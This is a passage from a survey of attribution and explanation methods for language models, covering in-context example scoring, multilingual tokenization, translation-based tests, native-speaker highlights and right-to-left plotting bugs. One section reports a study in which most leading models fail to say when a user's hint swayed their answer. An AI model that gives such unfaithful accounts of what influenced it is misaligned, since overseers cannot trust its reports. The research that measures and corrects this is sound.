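Shapley values are much easier to compute for a few examples than for the hundreds of tokens they contain. Exact values require one run of the model for each subset of examples, which means 16 runs for four examples and 256 for eight. A user with so few labeled examples can therefore avoid sampling error.

Miglani and colleagues demonstrate this with Captum, the software they describe. They computed how four labeled film reviews in the prompt affected the prediction "Positive" for a new review that praised a film's captivating plot. The baseline was the same prompt without the examples.

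| Content of the review | Label | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Lukewarm about the film, critical of the acting | Negative | −0.0413 |
| Enthusiastic about the story | Positive | −0.2751 |
| Calls the film a waste of time | Negative | −0.2085 |
| Declines to recommend the film | Negative | −0.0399 |

All four values are negative, and the only positive review has the lowest. The values add up to −0.565. If they are on the log scale that the software normally uses, the four examples together multiplied the probability of "Positive" by about 0.57. That probability may have been close to 1 without any examples, in which case they could hardly have raised it.

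Negative values do not mean that the examples have wrong labels. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) put 32 film-review sentences in the prompt and replaced between a quarter and all of them with edited versions. One edit changed "I can say" to "I can't say" in a sentence calling a film wonderful, and changed its label from positive to negative. Every label was still correct, but accuracy on ordinary sentences fell consistently, sometimes below what it was with no examples. Qiu and colleagues argue that an example's usefulness depends on the other examples and on the new text. An example's score for one review is therefore a poor reason to delete it from the prompt for all reviews.

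*DETAIL* (2024) treats in-context learning as if the model were fitting a small regression to the examples. The method fits a regression from the model's internal vectors for the examples to their labels, then calculates how giving an example slightly more weight would change the error on the new text. This takes a single run of the model but requires access to its internals.

The researchers put 20 examples in a prompt, removed the ten with the lowest scores and measured accuracy on 120 new texts. On SST-2, accuracy was 60.7% with DETAIL's scores, 45.8% with Integrated Gradients, 47.6% with LIME and 46.9% after removing ten examples at random. DETAIL took about 5 seconds and Integrated Gradients 458. In another test, DETAIL was much better at finding mislabeled examples than leaving out one example at a time, which did little better than random selection. Leaving out one example is the same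 idea as erasure, which did best in the tests by Ye and colleagues. The results may differ because, in a prompt with 20 ordinary examples, the others make up for the absence of any one.

The researchers also replaced the labels with meaningless letters, such as "A" and "B", to stop the model from using what it already knew about them. This removes much of the prior knowledge that makes scores hard to interpret, but that knowledge is also the main attraction of prompting for someone with few labels. The change made the task so hard that the model did no better than guessing on SST-2 after random removal, which may partly explain the poor results of Integrated Gradients and LIME. The experiment also measures which examples are useful, and these are not necessarily the ones the model relied on for a particular prediction.

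### Asking the model what it used

Researchers can ask a chat model directly which example it used. Ye and colleagues tried this by stating the correct answer in the prompt and asking the model to choose the single most helpful example. Larger models chose better, especially on linear-or-distinct and associative recall, while longer prompts made the choices worse. Gradient methods show the opposite of both trends. However, a capable model could choose the right example just by solving the puzzle again, so a good choice does not show that the model knows how it reached its answer.

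Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested whether a model's self-reports matched its behavior. They asked factual questions with a hint, such as a user's suggestion that the answer is X, and told the model to end with a line naming any information it had relied on. Then they asked each question four more times without the hint. They counted the hint as influential if the model answered X with the hint but at most once without it. They counted it as non-influential if the model answered X at least three times without the hint, or did not answer X with it.

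They scored the self-reports by balanced accuracy, the average of two rates: how often the model names an influential hint, and how often it leaves out a non-influential one. Guessing scores 0.50. Eleven leading models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on users' suggestions. Most of the models rarely reported being influenced. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, named the suggestion in 10% of the cases where it was influential, and GPT-6.1-sol did so in 17%. GPT-5 mini named it 71% of the time when it was influential but also 65% of the time when it was not, so its balanced accuracy was only (0.71 + 0.35)/2 = 0.53.

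Zhou, Sang and colleagues improved this by fine-tuning models on their own answers after correcting only the final line. They determined the correct line from the repeated questions, so the method requires no human annotation. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for Qwen3-8B and reached 0.85 to 0.90 for three other open models. When they instead trained Qwen3-8B to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning, balanced accuracy was 0.74 for the reasoning but stayed at 0.50 for the final line.

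The improvement carried over only partly to kinds of information that were not in the training data. It was large for a tag containing a supposedly verified answer (0.51 to 0.75) and negligible for notes in the system prompt (0.62 to 0.63). A version trained only on users' suggestions became worse at reporting the influence of tool outputs (0.72 to 0.53). The study did not include few-shot examples, which seem further from the training data than a system-prompt note because they show a pattern without stating the answer.

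The study also treats prior knowledge differently from Ye and colleagues. When a model would have given the same answer anyway, the study counts "none" as the correct report. In Ye and colleagues' tests with ambiguous examples, a method failed if it gave the decisive example no credit in that situation. Results from the two kinds of test are therefore not comparable, even where both measure influence by removing something from the prompt.

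Other recent work is more optimistic about self-reports. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that models' explanations of their own answers help predict their behavior on related questions, although some explanations cite a factor that had no effect or omit one that did. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) trains models to name the word that an attribution method identifies as most influential. Self-reports trained this way cannot be more reliable than the attribution method, so they are not an independent check on it.

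For a prompt with eight examples, measuring each example's influence takes so few runs that a user hardly needs to ask the model which one mattered. It takes nine runs, one with all the examples and one with each example removed. If two examples are near-duplicates, removing either one may change nothing, but computing exact Shapley values, which takes 256 runs, would reveal their shared effect.

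## Evidence from languages with little data

Most of the evidence so far comes from English, which the models had already learned well in pre-training. In a language with little text, problems arise before anyone labels an example. The tokenizer's vocabulary contains few whole words of the language, so it splits most words into pieces. Each word also appeared in only a few contexts during pre-training, so its vector carries less information about its meaning. There are hardly any human highlights to compare the scores with, because annotators have mostly worked in English.

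### One word, several scores

*Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (Zhao and Aletras, 2024) gives the example of "desagradable" (unpleasant), which a Spanish BERT keeps whole but multilingual BERT (mBERT) splits into "desa", "grada" and "ble". mBERT has a vocabulary of about 105,000 tokens for 104 languages, while separate BERT models for English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Hindi have about 167,000 between them.

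An attribution method scores each piece separately, and the user has to combine these scores into one per word. Suppose a Spanish review calls a film by a director named Etxeberria "lenta" (slow) and "desagradable". The scores below and the split of the name are invented.

| Word | Scores of the pieces | Sum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etxeberria | 0.08, 0.08, 0.08, 0.08, 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
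| desagradable | 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| lenta | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Taking the maximum of a word's piece scores instead of their sum reverses the ranking. The sum preserves completeness, so it is the natural choice for Integrated Gradients. With gradient norms, which are never negative, the sum favors words with many pieces because small, meaningless scores add up. The maximum avoids this but undervalues a word whose effect is spread over its pieces.

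Splitting a word into pieces can also change its total credit. Suppose a model's output is 1 if "lenta" and all three pieces of "desagradable" are present, and 0 otherwise. The Shapley value of each of the four tokens is then ¼, so "desagradable" gets ¾ in total and "lenta" gets ¼. If the user treats each word as a single unit, both words get ½. For erasure and Shapley values, it therefore seems better to remove whole words than to score the pieces separately and add up the scores.

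Similarly, a removal test that masks only the top 10% of tokens may hide "grada" but leave "desa" and "ble", which may be enough for the model to recognize the word. The prediction then hardly changes, even if the scores were right.

### Multilingual and monolingual models

People working in a language other than English can often choose between a multilingual model and one pre-trained only on that language. Zhao and Aletras compared the two kinds of model in English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Hindi, with three tasks per language. Their attribution methods were attention, attention multiplied by its gradient, input times gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLift, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a baseline input.

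The table shows comprehensiveness for four of the languages, averaged over tasks and methods. Zhao and Aletras divided it by the result for random scores, so a value of 1 is no better than random.

| Language | BERT | mBERT | RoBERTa | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.53 | 1.60 | 1.59 | 1.21 |
| French | 1.06 | 1.26 | 1.51 | 1.06 |
| Chinese | 1.14 | 1.27 | 1.16 | 1.00 |
| Hindi | 1.18 | 1.16 | 1.10 | 1.08 |

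XLM-R, a multilingual version of RoBERTa, did worse than the monolingual RoBERTa models, and in Chinese its explanations were no better than random. But mBERT mostly did better than the monolingual BERT models. Zhao and Aletras attribute the contrast to size, because XLM-R has at least 2.2 times as many parameters as its monolingual counterparts, while mBERT has only about 1.5 times as many. This doesn't explain why mBERT mostly did better than its counterparts, since it is also larger than they are.

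They then tested the large version of XLM-R. Its average deficit in sufficiency was 0.186, up from 0.100 for the base version, but its deficit in comprehensiveness was 0.197, slightly less than the base version's 0.226. Only the sufficiency results therefore support their conclusion that explanations become less faithful as multilingual models grow.

The tokenizer is a more plausible cause. XLM-R splits 26.1% of the English words in the study's data, compared with 7.6% for the English RoBERTa. Across English, Spanish and French, the increase in pieces per word from a monolingual model to a multilingual one correlated at −0.91 with the difference in comprehensiveness. But this correlation comes from only six comparisons. The three that involve XLM-R have more splitting and lower comprehensiveness than the three that involve mBERT, so any other difference between the two models could produce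 a similar correlation.

An experiment in French by Zhao and Aletras provides better evidence. They replaced XLM-R's tokenizer with that of the French RoBERTa, built new token vectors to match and kept XLM-R's other pre-trained weights. Comprehensiveness rose from 1.09 to 1.39 with attention scores and from 1.07 to 1.44 with Integrated Gradients. The French RoBERTa scored 1.57 and 1.67 respectively, so the change closed about three fifths of the gap between the two models in both cases.

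It is still unclear whether splitting words makes the scores less faithful or the test less accurate. Zhao and Aletras also ran "soft" versions of both tests, which alter every token to a degree that depends on its score instead of masking only the top ones. On these, multilingual and monolingual models did about equally well, as one would expect if the ordinary tests put XLM-R at a disadvantage by masking only parts of words.

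Hindi is the only one of the five languages with fairly little data. Its monolingual models were pre-trained on 0.3 and 1.5 billion tokens, compared with 59 billion for the French RoBERTa. Hindi also has the smallest gaps in the table, perhaps because its monolingual models are weak too. Basu and Chakraborty found that splitting alone does not predict how good the explanations are.

### Translations as matched inputs

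Removal tests require altered text, which may be especially unfamiliar to a model that was trained on little text in the language. Zaman and Belinkov (2022) avoid altering text in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* by comparing a sentence with its translation. They argue that if a multilingual model treats the two alike, a faithful method should give high scores to corresponding words.

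Zaman and Belinkov fine-tuned mBERT and XLM-R on English sentence pairs from MNLI, with three random seeds each. They then computed attribution scores for test pairs in English and in professional-style translations from the XNLI dataset. Software matched the words of each translation to the English words. Where several words corresponded to one, they added the scores of those words, so the scores of "20" and "Uhr" in German were summed to match "8pm". They computed the rank correlation between the English scores and the matched scores, and averaged it over Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French.

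They compared eight types of attribution method. The table shows some of the results, together with plausibility (mean average precision) for BERT on the English e-SNLI data.

| Method | Agreement between translations | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient, L2 norm | 0.72 | 0.651 |
| Input times gradient, average | 0.06 | 0.395 |
| Layer activation, L2 norm | 0.70 | 0.437 |
| Integrated Gradients, L2 norm | 0.61 | 0.633 |
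| Integrated Gradients, average | 0.19 | 0.473 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.57 | 0.653 |
| Shapley Value Sampling | 0.23 | 0.522 |
| LIME | 0.04 | 0.407 |

Zaman and Belinkov correctly conclude that no method is best on both tests, but input times gradient with the L2 norm ranks first on one and is only 0.002 behind the best method on the other. As in the English studies, the choice between the L2 norm and a signed average mattered more than most choices between methods.

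The translation test separated the methods far better than removal tests did. On the same task in English, comprehensiveness, a removal test, ranged only from 0.28 to 0.32. But clear separation does not show that the translation test measures faithfulness. Layer activation reads off the values inside one layer of the model, and its results were identical whichever output Zaman and Belinkov chose to explain. A method whose results do not depend on the prediction can hardly be faithful to it, yet layer activation scored 0.70 on the translation test. Methods may do well on it by giving high scores to the same kinds of words in every language. A model may also rely on different cues in English and German, in which case faithful explanations should disagree.

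Agreement was lower for the three languages on which the models performed worst. Averaged over all methods, it was 0.36 to 0.41 for the four European languages, 0.27 for Swahili, 0.25 for Urdu and 0.14 for Thai. Accuracy was 73 to 77% for the European languages and 58 to 63% for the other three. Across the seven languages, the correlation between accuracy and agreement was 0.83.

The lower correlation could mean that explanations are less faithful in poorly covered languages, but there are other possible causes. A less accurate model more often gives a sentence pair and its translation different labels, and their explanations should then differ. Errors in matching words also lower the correlation, and the matching software presumably makes more of them in languages with little data. Thai had the lowest agreement of any language, even though the model was more accurate on Thai than on the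 other two of the three. Thai is written without spaces between words, which makes matching harder.

### Highlights copied from English

Measuring plausibility in other languages requires highlights in those languages. Zaman and Belinkov created a dataset called e-XNLI without having anyone annotate it from scratch. They computed gradient scores for the English sentence pairs with a fine-tuned mBERT, treated words that scored above a threshold as highlighted, and copied the highlights to the matching words in 14 other languages.

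These "highlights" are therefore the output of an attribution method, so using them for evaluation favors methods similar to the one that produced them. When Zaman and Belinkov scored the original method against its own English highlights, it naturally got a perfect 1.0. Its scores in the other languages ranged from 0.54 for Chinese to 0.93 for Thai. These scores reflect how well translation and word matching preserve the model's explanations, not how well the explanations agree with people.

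Annotators checked the automatic highlights in 30 examples for each of four languages. The F1 score, which combines the share of automatic highlights that the annotators accepted with the share of the annotators' highlights that the software had found, was 0.68 for Arabic, 0.74 for Turkish, 0.79 for English and 0.85 for Russian. The annotators corrected existing highlights, so they may have accepted some that they would not have chosen themselves. Zaman and Belinkov did no such check for Swahili, Urdu or Thai, and they advise caution in using the dataset.

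### Highlights from native speakers

*X-MuTeST* (Rehman, Kasu and colleagues, 2026) collected highlights from fluent speakers of Telugu and Hindi. Three annotators per language marked the words that make a social media post hateful, in 4,492 Telugu, 6,004 Hindi and 6,334 English posts. Agreement was moderate at first, so the annotators received more guidance and annotated the data again, reaching a kappa of 0.81 to 0.85. The highlights became more consistent partly because the annotators had learned the same rules.

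Native speakers notice details that a translation could miss. One Hindi post says that whoever feels offended may comment, since dogs are allowed to bark. The annotators marked the expressions for "feels offended", "dogs" and "bark", while three chat models picked out only "dogs".

LIME explanations of fine-tuned encoders matched the highlights better in Telugu (an F1 score of 0.51 to 0.55) than in Hindi (0.31), but the Telugu scores may be no better than chance because the posts are so short. The average Telugu post has 6.5 words, about three of them highlighted if it is hateful. If hateful posts are about average in length, choosing half of their words at random would score about 0.49, and choosing five would score about 0.59. In Hindi, where posts average 19 words, choosing five at random would score only about 0.21.

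Rehman and colleagues also propose their own attribution method, which compares the output for the full text with the output for each phrase of one to three words on its own. As published, the formula gives a phrase a high score when the two outputs differ, so a slur that by itself produces the same output as the full text would score zero. This seems backwards, which makes the LIME results easier to interpret.

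### Training a model to match the highlights

Once highlights exist, a developer can also use them in training. Rehman and colleagues added a penalty to the training objective:

total loss = 0.3 × (attention loss) + 0.7 × (classification loss)

The attention loss is large when the model gives little attention to the highlighted words. The next table compares LIME explanations of ordinary models with those of models trained with this loss. MuRIL is an encoder pre-trained for Indian languages.

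| Language and encoder | Agreement with highlights | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| English, XLM-R | 0.389 → 0.467 | 0.650 → 0.745 |
| English, MuRIL | 0.391 → 0.455 | 0.737 → 0.799 |
| Hindi, XLM-R | 0.307 → 0.313 | 0.665 → 0.701 |
| Hindi, MuRIL | 0.312 → 0.316 | 0.559 → 0.689 |
| Telugu, XLM-R | 0.514 → 0.549 | 0.647 → 0.740 |
| Telugu, MuRIL | 0.552 → 0.561 | 0.668 → 0.697 |

Training on highlights raised agreement by 6 to 8 points in English but by less than one point in Hindi. In Telugu, switching from XLM-R to MuRIL helped about as much as training XLM-R on thousands of annotated posts. Someone with a limited budget should therefore probably look for a better-suited encoder before paying for highlights. Comprehensiveness rose in every case, though part of the rise may come from more confident predictions, whose probability can drop further when words are removed.

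In *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026) applied a similar penalty to attention, Integrated Gradients, input times gradient and LIME scores. They used about 20,000 English posts and about 6,500 in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English that is common on Indian social media and has no standard spelling. For posts labeled harmful, the penalty was the divergence between the distribution of the scores and that of the highlights.

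Training attention this way improved classification slightly, from 78 to 80% accuracy in English and from 84 to 86% in Hinglish. The attention scores of the trained models agreed fairly well with the highlights in English (an F1 score of 0.58 for the top-scoring words) but poorly in Hinglish (0.21), where LIME did best (0.45). One possible reason is that the penalty for departing from the highlights was much weaker in Hinglish. Qureshi and colleagues chose its weight by classification performance, and the best value was 5 for English but only 0.05 for Hinglish.

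They do not report how well the ordinary models' scores agreed with the highlights, so readers cannot tell from their results how much the training improved plausibility. They are also inconsistent about Hinglish. In the appendix, they describe attention as the most plausible method on both datasets, but in the main results it is well behind LIME.

Training a model's attention to match the words people highlight also does not make attention a faithful explanation. In Hinglish, removing the words with the most attention lowered the model's confidence by 0.30, a smaller drop than for any of the other three methods. The model could evidently still base much of its prediction on other words.

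### Asking for explanations in English

Companies that serve users in many languages often want explanations in English, for staff who don't read the user's language. In *Lost in Interpretation*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026) tested how explaining in English affects the evidence a model cites. They gave Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B texts in Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali and asked for a label, evidence copied word for word from the text, and a written explanation in the text's language or in English.

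The models selected the evidence themselves, so the results do not test attribution scores. They are still relevant because users who cannot compute scores may well ask a chat model which words were important, and because plausibility and faithfulness moved in opposite directions.

On e-SNLI, asking Qwen for English explanations raised the agreement between the evidence it cited and human highlights from 0.375 to 0.507 in Bengali. In Hindi, agreement rose from 0.417 to 0.467, but comprehensiveness, the share of predictions that change when the cited evidence is masked, fell from 0.719 to 0.461. Comprehensiveness fell in all 24 combinations of task, language and model, while agreement rose in 16 of them. Accuracy never changed by more than about one percentage point.

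Banerjee and colleagues give an example in which a model predicts whether a woman used an umbrella because of the rain. When the model's explanation is in Hindi, the evidence includes both the rain and her taking the umbrella, and masking these words changes the prediction. The evidence for the English explanation includes only the rain, and masking it does not change the prediction. Hate speech was the main exception to the rise in agreement. For one Chinese post, the evidence for the English explanation omitted the slur that had determined the label.

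In all 24 combinations, there was a rise in the share of predictions that stayed the same when *only* the evidence remained. Banerjee and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the evidence reads like a good summary but is not what the model relied on. A simpler possibility is that the model reacts less to any masking, so its prediction changes less often in both tests, whichever words it cited. Masking the same number of random words under both instructions would show which explanation is right.

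The human highlights are also uncertain, because they are translations. For e-SNLI, Banerjee and colleagues machine-translated the annotators' written explanations separately from the texts, then looked for exact matches between the two. If the translations used different Bengali words for "umbrella", the match was lost. Bilingual annotators checked 50 translations per language for changes in meaning, but this check cannot restore missing matches.

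### Sumerian

*How Low is Too Low?*, by Bansal, Choudhary and colleagues (2021), studies Sumerian, a language that has no native speakers and that experts do not fully understand. It survives on clay tablets from about 2900 BC onwards, most of them administrative records. The researchers had 1.43 million short phrases for pre-training and about 10,500 translated phrases from the main type of record.

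Researchers trained several models to translate Sumerian into English and used Integrated Gradients to score how much each Sumerian word contributed to each English word. An expert marked the words that should have mattered. In a phrase about barley rations for weavers, the correct Sumerian word for "barley" received high scores in two models trained without translated examples, but the models produced "Monthy" and "Basketoftablets" instead. If the scores are right, these models had found the relevant word without learning its meaning, which suggests that more translated examples would help.

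For English words like "of" and "under", which have no direct Sumerian equivalent, even the expert had to infer the source from context. There was no single correct explanation to compare with the scores. Bansal and colleagues discuss only individual examples and do not calculate overall agreement. The study therefore shows that attribution methods can run on such a language, but not that their scores are reliable.

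Sumerian also shows that the kind of data scarcity matters. Experts had labeled about 25,000 Sumerian phrases for grammatical categories and names, far more than the eight English reviews someone might use to adapt RoBERTa. On grammatical categories, a simple statistical model with handwritten rules had an F1 score of 0.991, compared with 0.949 for a RoBERTa pre-trained on Sumerian. Where experts can write such rules, a model that is easier to explain may also be more accurate.

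### Scores that nobody can read

Popular tools for SHAP and LIME assume that text runs from left to right. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (Zia and Malik, 2026) shows that these tools' plots can reverse the letters of Urdu, Arabic, Persian and Hebrew words and break apart letters that should join. The scores remain valid, but they are useless if the software prints the words wrongly.

To measure the damage, they printed 200 words per language as plot labels, had text-recognition software read them back, and counted the errors. An error rate of 0 means perfect recovery, and one near 1 means almost nothing was recovered.

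| Language | Default plot | Common workaround | Corrected plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.820 | 0.011 | 0.013 |
| Persian | 0.838 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| Hebrew | 0.842 | 0.131 | 0.136 |
| Urdu | 0.979 | 0.998 | 0.361 |

Many programmers reorder the letters and substitute their joined forms as a workaround, but this fails for Urdu because the usual Urdu fonts lack those forms. Most of the remaining errors in the corrected Urdu plots come from the recognition software, which had an error rate of 0.374 even on large, correctly printed words.

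These figures are for version 3.10.8 of Matplotlib, the plotting software that SHAP and LIME tools use. Version 3.11.0, released in June 2026, fixed the default plots for Arabic and Persian but made the workaround print words backwards in all four languages, without any error message. Zia and Malik explained simple word-count classifiers, not pre-trained models, but the problem is the same for any model because it arises after the scores are computed. A developer who doesn't read Urdu may not notice the problem, so someone who reads the language should check a few plots before anyone relies on them.

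### How scarce the data really are

The following grouping by available text is approximate. It leaves out Hinglish, which draws on two languages.

| Text available | Languages in these studies | Evidence about attribution scores |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty | English, Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Spanish | Removal and translation tests; independent human highlights only in English |
| A moderate amount | Bulgarian, Hebrew, Hindi, Persian, Thai | Removal tests and native highlights for Hindi; translation tests for Bulgarian and Thai |
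| Little | Bengali, Swahili, Telugu, Urdu | Translation tests for Swahili and Urdu; removal tests and native highlights for Telugu |
| Almost none | Sumerian | Individual examples with one expert's annotations |

Even the four languages in the third group are far from the least-resourced. Urdu has about 230 million speakers, and XLM-R's pre-training data include all four. Most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages are not among the 100 that XLM-R was pre-trained on, and Sumerian is the only one of these missing languages that the studies tested.

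African languages are especially rare in this research. Swahili is the only sub-Saharan language in the table, and its highlights in e-XNLI come from a model. Researchers have now annotated the words that explain sentiment in Amharic and Hausa texts, and have applied LIME and SHAP to sentiment models for South African languages. It is too early to say whether attribution methods rank differently in African languages than in English.

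These studies also had plenty of labels. Zaman and Belinkov trained on about 400,000 English sentence pairs before testing on Swahili, and Rehman and colleagues had thousands of labeled posts in each language. Nobody seems to have tested attribution scores on a model trained with a few dozen examples in a poorly covered language. A researcher could now do this with the Telugu data by training on 32 posts, keeping the rest for testing, and comparing the scores with the native speakers' highlights as the training set grows.
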